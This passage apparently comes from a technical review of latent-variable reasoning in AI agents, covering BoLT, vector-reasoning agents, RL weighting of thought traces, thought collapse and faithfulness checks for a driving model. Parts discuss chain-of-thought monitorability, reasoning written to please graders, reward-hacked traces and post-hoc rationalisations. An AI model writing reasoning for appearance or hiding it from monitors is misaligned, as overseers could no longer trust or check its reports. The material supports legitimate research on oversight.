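The target for each trace is p(z, a | h), which the original model can compute. In the example, the targets are 0.30, 0.27 and 0, so the copy should, in proportion, write trace A 53% of the time and trace B 47% of the time. Reinforcement learning that maximised this quantity would always choose A, the trace with the highest target, even though B is more reliable.

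Hu and colleagues match the targets using a generative flow network (GFlowNet), a method for sampling objects in proportion to a score. Its loss compares two points at which the same trace could stop, and is zero when the ratio of the copy's probabilities of stopping at those points equals the ratio of their targets. Because the loss uses only these ratios, the method never computes the sum over all traces.

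To fill in a missing sentence in a story, the copy reads both the beginning and the ending, but to answer questions it reads only the question, because the system has to find the answer. Before the answer is produced, the copy writes a trace, and it learns to write traces that are likely under the original model's posterior. The original model then reads the question and the trace and produces the answer, so the answer can depend on the question directly as well as through the trace.

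In one experiment, GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, classified sentences from film reviews as objective or subjective. With 10 labelled examples, the amortised method reached 71.4% accuracy, compared with 64.3% for training on the labels without reasoning. With 20 examples, the scores were 81.1% and 69.1%. With 50, training without reasoning scored slightly higher, at 89.7% compared with 87.7%, so a model with enough examples could do the task without a reasoning trace.

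In a second experiment, the same model added and subtracted integers using a calculator that accepted only two numbers at a time. The training data had 50 problems with worked solutions and 1,000 with only answers, all involving three or four numbers.

| Accuracy (%) | Three numbers | Four numbers | Five numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 worked solutions in the prompt | 35.5 | 21.0 | 10.5 |
| Training on worked solutions | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
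| Reward maximisation (PPO) | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
| Amortised sampling | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

Maximising reward produced traces that scored highly but contained no valid calculator calls. Useful traces in this task contain such calls, which run outside the model. Part of z is therefore a series of environment actions, although the formula treats the whole trace as latent.

### BoLT: inferring the thoughts behind ordinary text

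*Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) applies the latent-variable model to web pages, where h is the earlier part of a document, a is the next few sentences, and z is the unstated knowledge and reasoning behind them. Its method, Bootstrapping Latent Thoughts (BoLT), trains one network both to write a thought before a passage and to infer a thought from the passage. Each training example puts the thought before or after the passage with equal probability, and a marker in the text indicates the task.

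In each round of BoLT, the model reads a passage and writes four candidate thoughts. Each receives the weight

w = p(z, a | h) / q(z | h, a)

where q is the model's probability of writing the thought after reading the passage. The software picks one candidate at random in proportion to these weights, and the next model trains on the chosen thoughts together with the passages.

The weights correct for the model's knowledge of the passage. Suppose, in the multiplication example, a model that had seen the answer wrote A, B and C with probabilities 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The weights would be 1.5, 0.9 and 0. Multiplying each probability by its weight gives 0.30, 0.27 and 0, which are the posterior proportions. With only four candidates, the correction is approximate. Phan and colleagues were using weights of the same form when their generator collapsed to empty traces, and they attribute the collapse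 to the weights favouring short traces. BoLT starts with a model already trained on thoughts from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, which may help prevent such a collapse.

Ruan and colleagues report their largest gain from training on thoughts written by GPT-4o-mini. They trained TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, on mathematical web text. After repeated training on the text alone, it scored 5.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Adding GPT-4o-mini's thoughts raised the score to 25.4%, compared with 19.4% when GPT-4o-mini rewrote the documents to include reasoning. In the bootstrapping experiments, TinyLlama wrote its own thoughts after the initial training, and its performance improved for at least three rounds.

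They also found that it matters whether the model's reasoning is marked as thought. When they suppressed the markers at test time and gave the example reasoning as ordinary text, the model trained on GPT-4o-mini's thoughts fell from 25.4% to 20.3% on MATH and from 33.6% to 23.0% on GSM8K. The model had learned to reason in a particular format. The test does not show how much of the drop came from worse reasoning and how much from a change in how the model used its reasoning.

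### Agents that reason in vectors

The latent variable doesn't have to be text. *Adaptive Latent Agentic Reasoning* (Jung, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that replace most of their written reasoning with vectors. At each turn, the agent first outputs a token that selects either vectors or text. If it selects vectors, a small added network converts the model's current internal state into a vector, which the model reads as its next input. After four of these steps, the agent writes its command. The policy is π(a | h, z), so the command can still depend on everything in the context.

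Jung and colleagues have no correct vectors for the model to imitate, so they train the vectors indirectly, through the model's commands. They first have the model complete tasks with written reasoning. They then keep the successful runs, replace each stretch of reasoning with four vectors, and train the model to reproduce the original commands. A second stage uses reinforcement learning to teach the agent when to use vectors. If f is the share of turns with vectors, the main part of the reward is 1 + 0.3f for a successful run and −0.3f for a failed one. The choice between vectors and text therefore affects the reward directly, so it isn't strictly an internal action.

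| Agent's reasoning | Search: accuracy (%) | Search: tokens | Tool use: accuracy (%) | Tool use: tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text at every turn (original model) | 42.7 | 236 | 86.1 | 760 |
| Vectors at every turn | 40.5 | 112 | 88.8 | 87 |
| Mixture of vectors and text | 41.7 | 133 | 89.2 | 117 |

The search results are for a model with seven billion parameters, the larger of two, and the tool-use model has four billion. These results suggest that many commands don't require written reasoning. The comparison isn't exact, because the agents with vectors also trained on successful runs, which could have improved their commands in other ways.

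It is also unclear how much the vectors contribute. Increasing their number from one to four raised accuracy from 40.6% to 41.7% in search and from 87.4% to 89.2% in tool use. The comparison starts at one vector, so it doesn't show whether the agent could choose most commands well enough with none.

The mixed agent tended to write text when it had to plan. On five of the six search benchmarks, written reasoning was most common in the first turn. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, for example, the agent wrote text in 56% of first turns but only 7% of turns from the fifth onwards.

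The vectors this agent chooses are a fixed function of the history, like the hidden plan k discussed earlier. The posterior over them therefore equals the prior, and I(z; a | h) is zero whether or not the command depends on the vectors.

### Latent update actions in a robot

Lei and Shan (2026), in *Think Less, Act Early*, describe a robot model called AVA-VLA whose hidden reasoning does include random choices. A *vision-language-action model* takes camera images and instructions as input and outputs movements. AVA-VLA also has an internal state z. Its reasoning policy draws an internal action u, a list of 64 numbers, from a normal distribution, and u controls how z changes:

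u ~ π_reason(u | z, o)

z′ = z + g(z, o, u)

After one or more updates, a separate action policy chooses the movement:

a ~ π_exec(a | z, o)

The observation o includes the instruction and the interaction history, so there is a direct path from o to the action. The robot moves when a gate estimates that further updates would not help much.

This resembles a thought MDP, but with a different reward. To keep the hidden state stable, Lei and Shan subtract one penalty for randomness in the choice of u and another for large changes in z, so the internal actions affect the reward directly.

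On LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, AVA-VLA succeeded 98.3% of the time with its latent reasoning and 95.8% without it. The full model took 145 milliseconds per decision, compared with 892 milliseconds for a model that reasons explicitly. On CALVIN, where a robot attempts five tasks in a row, Lei and Shan give two different averages for the number of tasks completed, 4.77 and 4.65. The success rates they list add up to 4.66, which supports the lower figure.

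The gain over OpenVLA-OFT, whose architecture AVA-VLA uses, was smaller. OpenVLA-OFT scored 96.8% on LIBERO with one policy for all the tasks, while a version of AVA-VLA with the hidden state but no reinforcement learning scored 96.6%. As in Thought Cloning, giving the model a way to represent a plan was not enough to improve its actions.

Lei and Shan also trained probes to read information from z. The probes located the robot's hand to within 1.39 cm on average and identified the gripper's state 96.2% of the time. These results show that z contains this information, but the action policy might not use it. The model also receives the joint positions and gripper state as input, so z may only duplicate information that reaches the action by the direct path. Testing whether the policy uses z would require replacing z while keeping o fixed.

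### Vectors trained from written reasoning

*ReGuLaR* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses written reasoning to guide the hidden reasoning vectors of a language model that answers maths questions and describes molecules. Software divides each written trace into segments and renders each segment as an image, which a vision model converts into a vector. The language model learns to draw its own vectors from normal distributions that depend on the question and the earlier vectors. Training favours vectors that make the correct answer likely, predict the words in their segments and stay close to the vectors from the images. At test time, the model receives only the question. This training method could make hidden reasoning easier to interpret, although the model isn't an agent.

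They call the distribution of vectors given the question a posterior, although it is not conditioned on the answer. In the terms used above, it is the prior p(z | h), because it describes the reasoning the model produces before answering. They use "prior" for the distribution that training builds from the written reasoning.

Wang and colleagues also assume that the words of a segment depend on the question and the other segments only through that segment's vector. Their system enforces this by giving only the vector to the part of the network that predicts the words. But the answer term is p(a | h, z), so the answer can still come directly from the question.

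With a one-billion-parameter Llama model, ReGuLaR averaged 45.6% accuracy on four sets of maths questions, using about three vectors per question. CoLaR, the best earlier method in the comparison, averaged 41.7% with 4.7 vectors. When ReGuLaR compressed the entire reasoning trace into one vector, its accuracy on MATH averaged 11.9% across four models, against 7.8% for CoLaR with 62 vectors. On a molecule description task, ReGuLaR trained only on text did about as well with one vector as written reasoning did with hundreds of tokens.

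Because each ReGuLaR vector is trained to predict the words in a segment, a researcher could list the words it makes most likely. The list would be a limited guide to the reasoning because it wouldn't show the order of the words. The network predicts every word in a segment from the same vector, without using the word's position. The list therefore couldn't distinguish "alpha is locked and beta is unlocked" from "alpha is unlocked and beta is locked".

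### Replacing reasoning that nobody can read

Reasoning is harder to replace when it consists of vectors rather than text. In the file-system task, an experimenter can write "beta.log is unlocked" in a text trace, but nobody knows which vectors would encode the same information in a particular network. The experimenter can instead copy the vectors from a run in which the file was unlocked. As with text, the result equals p(a | h, z) if the copied vectors make up all of z and the software recomputes everything that depends on them.

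The copied vectors may be unfamiliar in their new context. A model that samples text can write many traces for the same history, which gives an experimenter natural replacements. Jung and colleagues' agent produces only one set of vectors for each history once it has chosen that mode, so any replacement is off-policy. If the command changes, the cause could be either the information in the new vectors or the unusual input.

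AVA-VLA's z also persists between actions and can retain information from earlier observations. An experimenter who edits the record of those observations must also recalculate z from the edited record or replace it.

Reasoning is also harder to monitor when it is a vector instead of text. Hu and Clune could stop their agent when its written thought named a forbidden action, but the same check on a vector would require a reliable probe. Jung and colleagues recommend monitoring the agent's actions and keeping written reasoning or additional logs when the stakes are high.

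## Reinforcement learning with separate weights on thoughts and actions

Developers often train agents that reason in text by rewarding only the results of their environment actions. The reasoning trace earns nothing of its own, but training still changes it. For a single step with reward R(a), the expected reward is

J = Σ_z Σ_a π(z | h) · π(a | h, z) · R(a)

and its gradient is

∇J = E[ (R(a) − b) · (∇ log π(z | h) + ∇ log π(a | h, z)) ]

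where E[·] is the average over the traces and actions that the agent samples. The baseline b, often the average reward for that history, reduces random variation in the updates without changing their average. The same number, R(a) − b, multiplies both terms. After a better-than-average result, the update therefore makes both the trace and the action more likely.

This happens even if the action does not depend on the trace. Suppose beta.log is unlocked and the agent should move it, which it does 90% of the time regardless of what it has written. In one run it writes "beta.log is locked" and then moves the file. The reward is 1 and the baseline is 0.9, so the false statement and the correct command each get a credit of 0.1. Over many runs the credit for the trace averages to zero, so the wording changes only by chance. The credit also averages to zero in TRICE when the final line does not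 depend on the steps.

If the action does depend on the trace, the first term favours traces that lead to successful actions, whether or not they are true. The agent that swaps "locked" and "unlocked" but acts correctly would get full credit for its reasoning.

### Weighting the thought by λ

In *Fine-Tuning Large Vision-Language Models as Decision-Making Agents via Reinforcement Learning*, Zhai, Bai and colleagues (2024) gave the two terms different weights. They trained a version of LLaVA, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text as input, on four number and card tasks and on a version of ALFWorld with pictures. At each step, the model writes its thoughts and then names an action. Software executes that action, or a random legal one if it can't find an action in the text.

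They used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which compares the probability of an output under the updated model with its probability under the model that produced it. Once this ratio has moved past a limit, often 20%, PPO stops pushing the output further in that direction. The ratio requires a log-probability for the action, and Zhai and colleagues were concerned that the long trace would dominate it, although the software uses only the action. They therefore scaled down the thought term:

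λ · log π(z | h) + log π(a | h, z)

with λ between 0.2 and 0.5.

Suppose a trace has a log-probability of −60 and the action after it has −1. An update then raises these to −59.5 and −0.95.

| λ | Weighted sum before the update | Share from the trace | PPO ratio after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −61 | 98% | 1.73 |
| 0.5 | −31 | 97% | 1.35 |
| 0.2 | −13 | 92% | 1.16 |
| 0 | −1 | 0% | 1.05 |

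With λ = 1, the ratio is far past the 20% limit, almost entirely because of the trace. PPO would stop reinforcing both the trace and the action, even though the action's own probability has risen by only 5%. With λ = 0.2, PPO can keep training on this output. The trace still supplies most of the sum, so the lower λ only reduces the imbalance.

In Zhai and colleagues' own tasks, the average log-probability of a thought trace ranged from −2.2 in Blackjack to −37.6 in Points24, a game of making 24 from four cards. The average log-probability of the action was −0.4 in ALFWorld and 0.0, to one decimal place, in the other four tasks. In those four, the model typically gave its action a probability above 95% once it had written its thoughts. The prompt's template ends the thoughts by naming the chosen action, so the model may have copied it. But an agent that had chosen its action from the picture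 before writing anything would be equally certain.

A nearly certain action also contributes almost no gradient, because its probability can barely increase. So most of the learning in the four number and card tasks probably came through the thought term, even though Zhai and colleagues introduced λ to limit that term.

### What the weighted sum measures

Zhai and colleagues write the weighted sum as log π(a | h), but it is not the logarithm of the action's probability. In the example, the joint probability of this trace and this action is e⁻⁶¹, or about 3 × 10⁻²⁷. The action's marginal probability, π(a | h), is the joint probability summed over all possible traces, as in the latent-variable methods. If every trace led to the action with probability e⁻¹, the marginal would be about 0.37, however unlikely each trace was. Exponentiating the weighted sum with λ = 0.2 gives e⁻¹³, or about 2 ×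 10⁻⁶, which matches neither the joint nor the marginal probability. The result isn't a probability, because the values for all possible outputs add up to more than 1. With two equally likely traces and λ = 0.5, for example, they add up to about 1.41.

A plain policy gradient doesn't need the marginal. Its gradient is

∇ log π(a | h) = Σ_z π(z | h, a) · (∇ log π(z | h) + ∇ log π(a | h, z))

When an agent samples a trace and then an action, the traces that precede a given action follow the posterior π(z | h, a). Averaging the unweighted sum of the thought and action gradients over these runs therefore gives the right gradient for the action. Setting λ, the weight on thoughts, below 1 makes the average update wrong, but it reduces noise from long traces and interference from PPO's limit on policy changes. If thoughts and actions had separate networks, as in Thought Cloning, this would act roughly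 like a slower learning rate for thoughts, but in a shared network it changes the direction of the update.

Zhai and colleagues tested on one task whether the exchange is worthwhile. In NumberLine, the agent reads a target and a current number from an image and moves the current number up or down by 1. Training worked with λ between 0.3 and 0.5 but failed at 0.1 and below and at 0.7 and above. The failure at low values is consistent with the action term having little gradient. The failure at high values is harder to attribute to long traces, because NumberLine's thought term averaged only −3.4. The best range may also differ for Points24, where the thought term is about ten times as large.

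They also trained the model to act without writing thoughts. The table gives the highest success rate during training.

| Success (%) | With thoughts | Without thoughts |
|---|---|---|
| NumberLine | 89.4 | 26.9 |
| EZPoints (make 12 from two cards) | 50.0 | 29.9 |
| Points24 | 2.3 | 0 |
| Blackjack | 40.2 | 40.4 |
| ALFWorld | 21.7 | 16.3 |

Thoughts helped a great deal in two of the tasks. But like the comparison of ReAct and Act, this one doesn't show that the actions depended on the content of the thoughts.

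### Credit for each token

λ applies the same weight to every reasoning token, useful or not. Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, describe POAD, which gives each token its own credit. A second network, the critic, predicts the final reward after each token, and the token's credit is roughly the change in that prediction.

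An accurate critic would solve the problem in the beta.log example. If the agent moves the file 90% of the time whatever it writes, the predicted reward stays at 0.9 throughout the trace and rises to 1 only at the command, so the command gets all the credit. If the agent follows its trace, the prediction changes within the trace, at the words where the agent decides whether the file is locked. Wen and colleagues did not test this case, because their agents wrote only commands or code.

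The main concern behind POAD was the discount factor. If every token counts as a time step and the factor is 0.95, a reward at the end of a 60-token output is discounted to about 5% of its value at the start of the output. POAD discounts between actions but not between the tokens of one action, so the best token-by-token policy agrees with the best policy over whole actions. Applying this rule to reasoning would also remove the penalty for delay that makes thoughts suboptimal in a thought MDP.

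With a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, POAD learned faster in simulated kitchen and household tasks than both a version that discounted every token and a method that gave credit to whole actions. Its advantage over the version that discounted every token was larger in data-science coding, where actions could be up to 128 tokens long.

### Thought collapse

Points24 was the one task on which Zhai and colleagues' training did not help (2.6% success before and 2.3% after). *GTR* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines what happened to the reasoning. In Points24, the agent builds a formula one number or operator at a time, which can take more than ten steps. A correct formula earns 10 points, and an illegal action or wrong formula loses 1.

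During training, the thoughts quickly lost their variety and stopped reflecting the cards. At two checkpoints the agent wrote "I should append '10' to the current formula" for different cards, and then chose 10. Wei and colleagues call this *thought collapse*. It also occurred with a 13-billion-parameter model and when they doubled training to 30,000 steps.

In that example, the action still agrees with the thought. The failure occurred in the step from the history to the thought, so a check for mismatches between thoughts and actions would not have detected it.

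Wei and colleagues' remedy is Guided Thought Reinforcement (GTR). At every step, GPT-4o reads the agent's thought, checks it against the image and rewrites it if necessary. It can run code that finds formulas equal to 24. Training then minimises

L = L_PPO(a) + L_imitate(z*)

where z* is the corrected thought and the second term is −log π(z* | h). To keep the agent from forgetting earlier lessons, each update draws on all the corrections so far.

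| Method | Points24 success (%) |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 3.0 |
| Zhai and colleagues' method | 2.5 |
| Imitating corrected thoughts, no reinforcement learning | 11.0 |
| GPT-4o | 2.5 |
| GPT-4o with the code tool | 13.5 |
| GTR | 17.5 |

In ALFWorld, without the text descriptions that earlier agents had received, Zhai and colleagues' method reached 4% and GTR 17%.

Wei and colleagues attribute the collapse to rewards that depend only on the action. Two results support the view that thoughts need guidance. The agent again showed signs of collapse when they gradually reduced the imitation term, and a model that only scored each thought did not raise the success rate. But the same kind of reward rarely caused collapse in the shorter card tasks, so it can't be sufficient on its own. In Points24 the agent almost never succeeds, so nearly every update discourages what it wrote. The corrector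 supplies information that the reward lacks, including formulas that work, but it brought no improvement without the code tool. GTR also adds a reward for correct formatting and ends hopeless games early, which may have helped.

It is unclear whether Wei and colleagues trained the agent on its thought tokens as well as its action tokens. Their diagram shows PPO updating only the action tokens, but their formula keeps the λ-weighted thought term. The formula also omits the thought trace z from the action term, which appears as π(a | h) instead of π(a | h, z), although the model still reads its own thoughts before acting.

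### The gap between knowing and doing

An agent can also reason correctly and then do something else. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly presses one of several buttons with unknown average payoffs. A standard strategy, the upper confidence bound (UCB), scores each button by its average reward so far plus a bonus that is larger for buttons tried less often, then presses the button with the highest score.

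Schmied and colleagues asked Gemma 2 27B, an open Google model, to write out the UCB algorithm, calculate the scores and act on them. It played 64 problems for 50 steps each, with up to 2,048 tokens per step. Its calculations gave the correct button in 87% of steps. But the model often chose greedily, pressing the button with the highest score among those it had already tried when the algorithm required an untried one.

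The paper reports 58% greedy and 21% optimal actions. These appear to be shares of all steps. If so, the model followed a correct calculation only about a quarter of the time (21 out of 87) and acted greedily after one 67% of the time (58 out of 87), close to the 64% in the paper's introduction.

So the model often reached a correct conclusion in its trace but did not act on it. The reward history may have influenced the choice directly. However, the trace also contains a score for every button, and the model could have taken the greedy choice from those scores. Replacing the scores in the trace while keeping the history fixed would separate these two explanations.

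Schmied and colleagues then trained the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions on rewards from the game. Their objective weights the thought and the action equally (λ = 1) and penalises large departures from the original model. Both models improved. With ten buttons, the smaller model tried 12 percentage points more of them after training. When it was trained without written reasoning, it barely matched the untrained model with reasoning. A low λ is therefore not always necessary, though these reasoning traces were at most 256 tokens long by default.

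Schmied and colleagues state in their abstract that training narrows the gap between knowing and doing, but they measured the gap in the 27-billion-parameter model, which they did not train. The smaller models could have played better because they calculated better, followed their calculations more closely, or started trying more buttons.

### Reasoning before a tool call

Rewarding only the final answer affects both how often an agent calls a tool and how much it writes before each call. In *PRIOR*, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained three copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, to zoom in on pictures and run code. Each copy first imitated its own set of 2,000 demonstrations, 1,500 of which used tools. The sets had similar total lengths but different numbers of tool calls, so those with more calls had less reasoning before each one. All three then went through the same reinforcement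 learning, which had 32 updates and rewarded only a correct final answer.

| Tool calls per demonstration | Reasoning tokens before each call | Runs with a tool, before and after reinforcement learning (%) | Final accuracy with tools available (%) | Final accuracy without tools (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 623 | 67.7 → 75.0 | 67.7 | 67.7 |
| 2–3 | 302 | 58.5 → 20.8 | 67.7 | 70.6 |
| 4 or more | 161 | 50.6 → 5.4 | 66.2 | 68.9 |

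The copy that had seen the most tool calls almost stopped using tools. Hu and colleagues explain this with an idealised model for a single question, in which each possible run gains probability in proportion to its reward minus the average reward. Let u be the share of runs that use a tool, p₁ their accuracy and p₀ the accuracy of the others. The average accuracy is u · p₁ + (1 − u) · p₀, so

du/dt = u · (p₁ − average) = u · (1 − u) · (p₁ − p₀)

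Tool use grows only if runs with tools succeed more often than runs without them. This broadly fits the results from before reinforcement learning, when access to tools lowered accuracy by 20 points for the copy trained on the longest series of calls, but by only 0.3 points for the copy trained on single calls.

In the remaining tool-using runs, the reasoning before the first call grew from 306 to 391 tokens in the middle group and from 266 to 385 in the group with the most calls, although nothing rewarded length. The model may have learned to plan more, or it may have stopped making the calls it used to make with little thought.

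To test whether this reasoning matters, Hu and colleagues took the set of demonstrations with the most calls and selected the 320 with the most reasoning per call. They repeated these to keep the total amount of training text about the same. Accuracy after reinforcement learning rose from 66.2% to 69.8%, and access to tools now raised accuracy by 1.2 points instead of lowering it by 2.7. A random selection with a similar mix of sources, tools and lengths reached 68.4%, which means that much of the gain came from something other than the reasoning. The remaining 1.4 points are less than two standard errors if the two scores, each from 6,431 questions, are independent.

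In a second test, the researchers edited the reasoning itself. They deleted about half of the text before each call in a larger selection of 720 demonstrations and left the questions, calls and results unchanged. Final accuracy fell from 67.9% to 65.9%, even though the model made twice as many training passes over the shortened versions. This is better evidence that the content of the reasoning matters for learning to use tools, but it doesn't show that a trained agent's calls depend on the reasoning it has just written.

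### How rewarding actions changes the reasoning

The equation for tool use also applies to any feature of a trace, such as a phrase or a habit of double-checking. For a fixed history, training makes the feature more common if runs that contain it succeed more often. The feature may improve the action, or it may only tend to appear alongside another part of the trace that does. Training can therefore reinforce wording that has no effect on what the agent does.

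Leaving the reasoning tokens out of the update would not keep the reasoning unchanged. With λ = 0 the update follows only ∇ log π(a | h, z), but one network usually produces both outputs. For a small step of size η, the log-probability of any trace z′ changes by about

η · (R(a) − b) · ⟨∇ log π(z′ | h), ∇ log π(a | h, z)⟩

The angle brackets mark a dot product, which is zero only if the two gradients are at right angles. There is no reason to expect that in a network that uses the same weights for thoughts and actions. The formula also doesn't predict whether the reasoning will become clearer or more obscure.

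For large models, the evidence concerns monitorability, the ability of a monitor to predict properties of an agent's behaviour, such as deception. High monitorability doesn't imply that the reasoning is faithful. In training runs for GPT-5.1 and o3, OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* found no meaningful loss of monitorability, on average across tasks, from reinforcement learning at the current scale of frontier models. But on some tasks that the models could do with less reasoning, their traces became shorter during training and monitorability fell. This is consistent with the theory, since a reward on actions preserves useful reasoning only where the action depends on it.

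Outsiders cannot assume that a frontier model's rewards depended only on its actions. OpenAI disclosed that graders, the language models whose scores feed into the reward, had access to the reasoning in some training of recent models. A grader that sees the reasoning can reward it for merely looking good, which gives the model an incentive to write such reasoning whether or not it determines the action. In *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, the AI safety organisation Redwood Research mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis of the evidence that this had not damaged monitorability. Some developers reward the text deliberately. One driving model, for example, earns reward for explanations consistent with its manoeuvres.

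An experimenter could isolate the effect of the thought term by training copies of one model with the same action reward and different values of λ, including zero. Swapping traces between histories, both before and after training, would show whether the actions had come to depend more or less on the text. Zhai and colleagues used almost this design in their NumberLine experiment but compared only success rates.

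## A driving model in which each step should depend only on the one before

The driving model that earns reward for consistent explanations comes from Foutter and colleagues. They start from an ordinary factorised policy, then add the much stronger assumption that each reasoning step should depend only on the one before it, and the action only on the last step.

At each decision, the model receives an observation o, which replaces the history h and consists of a camera image, the car's recent motion and a navigation instruction. The model then writes three pieces of reasoning and a path.

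| Symbol | Step | Example |
|---|---|---|
| z₁ | Scene description | A fallen tree blocks the lane, and the next lane is clear |
| z₂ | Justification | The dashed line allows the car to go around the tree |
| z₃ | Manoeuvre, one label for speed and one for steering | "Speed adapt", "lane change left" |
| a | Trajectory | 24 waypoints over the next six seconds |

By the chain rule, any such policy satisfies

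π(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = π(z₁ | o) · π(z₂ | o, z₁) · π(z₃ | o, z₁, z₂) · π(a | o, z₁, z₂, z₃)

Foutter and colleagues propose that a faithful policy has a simpler form:

π(z₁, z₂, z₃, a | o) = p(z₁ | o) · p(z₂ | z₁) · p(z₃ | z₂) · p(a | z₃)

This is a first-order Markov chain. It is stricter than full mediation, which would let the trajectory depend on the whole trace. In this chain, the justification can affect the trajectory only by changing the manoeuvre label. The advantage is that someone can check each link separately, as a premise and a conclusion.

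### Overwriting the manoeuvre

Foutter and colleagues distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. *Behavioural faithfulness* can be judged by reading traces. *Mechanistic faithfulness* is about what happens when an experimenter replaces a step. For the manoeuvre, it requires

p(a | do(z₃ = z₃′), o, z₁, z₂) = p(a | z₃′)

Replacing an earlier step should change the later ones too, so the trajectory is averaged over whatever the model writes next:

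p(a | do(z₂ = z₂′), o, z₁) = Σ p(z₃ | z₂′) · p(a | z₃)

where the sum is over manoeuvres z₃. In their example, the model has written "lane keeping" and an experimenter overwrites it with "turn right". The car must then turn right, and the image must have no other route by which to pull it back into its lane.

The equations don't quite guarantee this. A policy that drew its trajectory at random, whatever the label, would satisfy both. So would one that always turned left after writing "turn right", much like the agent that swaps "locked" and "unlocked". To get the behaviour in the example, we also have to assume that each link preserves meaning.

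### What the consistency checks can prove

Foutter and colleagues call mechanistic faithfulness impractical to optimise directly, so they check traces for consistency instead. In their formal model, a trace passes only if all five of these pairs are consistent: image and description, description and justification, justification and manoeuvre, manoeuvre and trajectory, and justification and trajectory.

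According to the paper's proposition, a mechanistically faithful policy always passes if the checks are perfect. This is because the policy produces each step from the one before, so each step fits the previous one, and anything in the trajectory must be traceable through the manoeuvre to the justification.

The first part needs the assumption about meaning. The second has a further problem. Suppose the justification is to brake gently for a cyclist well ahead, and the manoeuvre is "yield". The label doesn't specify how hard to brake, so a trajectory drawn from the label alone might brake hard. The justification and the trajectory would then disagree even though every link in the chain held, so the fifth check requires information that the chain can't carry.

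If we grant the assumptions, failing a check shows that a policy isn't mechanistically faithful, but passing doesn't show that it is. A planner could compute its path straight from the image and separately use the image to write an accurate description, a sensible justification and the right label. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge this and call such a trace a post-hoc rationalisation.

### What a manoeuvre label leaves out

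A trajectory has 24 waypoints, each with two coordinates and a heading, for a total of 72 numbers. One list of the labels has seven for speed and eleven for steering, which gives 77 combinations, or about 6.3 bits. If the trajectory depended only on these labels, the planner would have at most 77 distributions of trajectories across all roads.

"Turn right" describes both a tight city corner and a wide junction. Given only the label, the planner would draw from the same set of paths at both, and some of them would cross the kerb. "Stop" doesn't specify where the stop line is, and "lane keeping" doesn't specify whether the lane bends. A planner that can drive must therefore use more than the label, so the final step can't depend only on the one before.

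Foutter and colleagues' checks allow for this. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, to judge consistency, and instructed it to consult the camera image when comparing a manoeuvre with a trajectory. A path that swings far to one side still counts as lane keeping if the lane curves that way. The check therefore relies on road geometry that the planner would lack if each step depended only on the one before. In practice, their planner can also use the image, along with the whole trace, when it writes the waypoints.

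Would a weaker condition serve? Foutter and colleagues don't propose one, so what follows is analysis and not one of their results. Let m(a) be the manoeuvre that a trajectory carries out. We could require

p(m(a) | do(z₃), o) = p(m(a) | z₃)

The image could then affect the path but not the choice of manoeuvre. If an experimenter wrote "turn right" at ten junctions, the car should turn right at each, on a path that fits that junction. A designer could try to enforce this by giving the part that draws the path only the lane geometry and the car's motion.

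Even this condition is too strict for a real car. Some roads have no right turn, and if the reasoning misses a pedestrian, we would want the image to override it. A more realistic condition would apply only to manoeuvres that are possible and safe in the scene. The image could then still affect the trajectory directly, and someone would still have to decide how finely m should divide trajectories. If braking hard and braking gently count as the same manoeuvre, the text need not determine how hard the car brakes. But we can test the condition by replacing a label, and a competent driver could satisfy it.

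### Better driving without better reasoning

Reasoning can be functional, meaning it improves the action, without being faithful. Faithful reasoning may also fail to improve the action, for example if it accurately describes the model's bad reason for braking.

To see whether better driving goes with better reasoning, Foutter and colleagues compared two checkpoints of Alpamayo, an NVIDIA driving model, from before and after reinforcement learning. For each of 200 scenes, an annotator judged whether the checkpoints' explanations differed and whether each one fitted the image. The researchers separately recorded which checkpoint's path was closer to the real one.

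The later checkpoint improved its steering most reliably where its reasoning was also better, but it often improved where both explanations were equally ungrounded, or even where the earlier one was better. Foutter and colleagues call the link between reasoning and steering inconclusive. The comparison couldn't show whether the paths depend on the reasoning, because nobody replaced the reasoning text to see whether the paths changed. A car can follow a mistaken explanation, and training can improve the paths through weights that have little effect on the explanations.

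### Pinocchio

Foutter and colleagues then trained a critic, Pinocchio, to estimate whether each pair of steps is consistent. They collected 40,000 traces in equal parts from four sources: annotated human driving, the planner's own output, traces with one field replaced by that field from another trace, and traces they had deliberately corrupted using Gemini. Gemini labelled the pairs, and they fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-4B, to predict the labels.

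Four people also labelled 100 of the traces. Excluding ties, Gemini's labels matched the majority label in 87–95% of cases, depending on the pair. On 250 held-out traces, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy against Gemini's labels ranged from 78% to 94%.

One of the labels doesn't match the formal model. The second check is supposed to compare the justification with the scene description, but the prompt tells Gemini to compare it with the image and ignore the description. A justification that mentions a cyclist missing from the description could therefore pass, even though the planner in a strict chain would have no information about the cyclist.

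The planner's reward is the sum of three terms:

reward = −(trajectory error) + Σ log P(consistent) + (format score)

The middle term adds up Pinocchio's log-probabilities for the five pairs. If all five probabilities are 0.9, the sum is about −0.5. If one falls to 0.01, the sum drops to about −5.0, so a single clear contradiction outweighs four good links.

Foutter and colleagues trained this planner and four others from the same starting model on about 100,000 driving scenarios. The table gives results on about 20,000 scenarios from Germany, which none of the planners had trained on.

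| What the training rewarded | Trajectory error (m) | Traces passing every check (%) | Justification fits trajectory (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 6.12 | 27.7 | 43.2 |
| Low trajectory error only | 4.17 | 43.4 | 59.1 |
| Agreement with expert reasoning | 4.28 | 57.5 | 64.8 |
| Reasoning that makes the model's own trajectory more likely | 5.55 | 25.0 | 38.0 |
| Own trajectory less likely after swapped reasoning | 4.20 | 43.9 | 58.3 |
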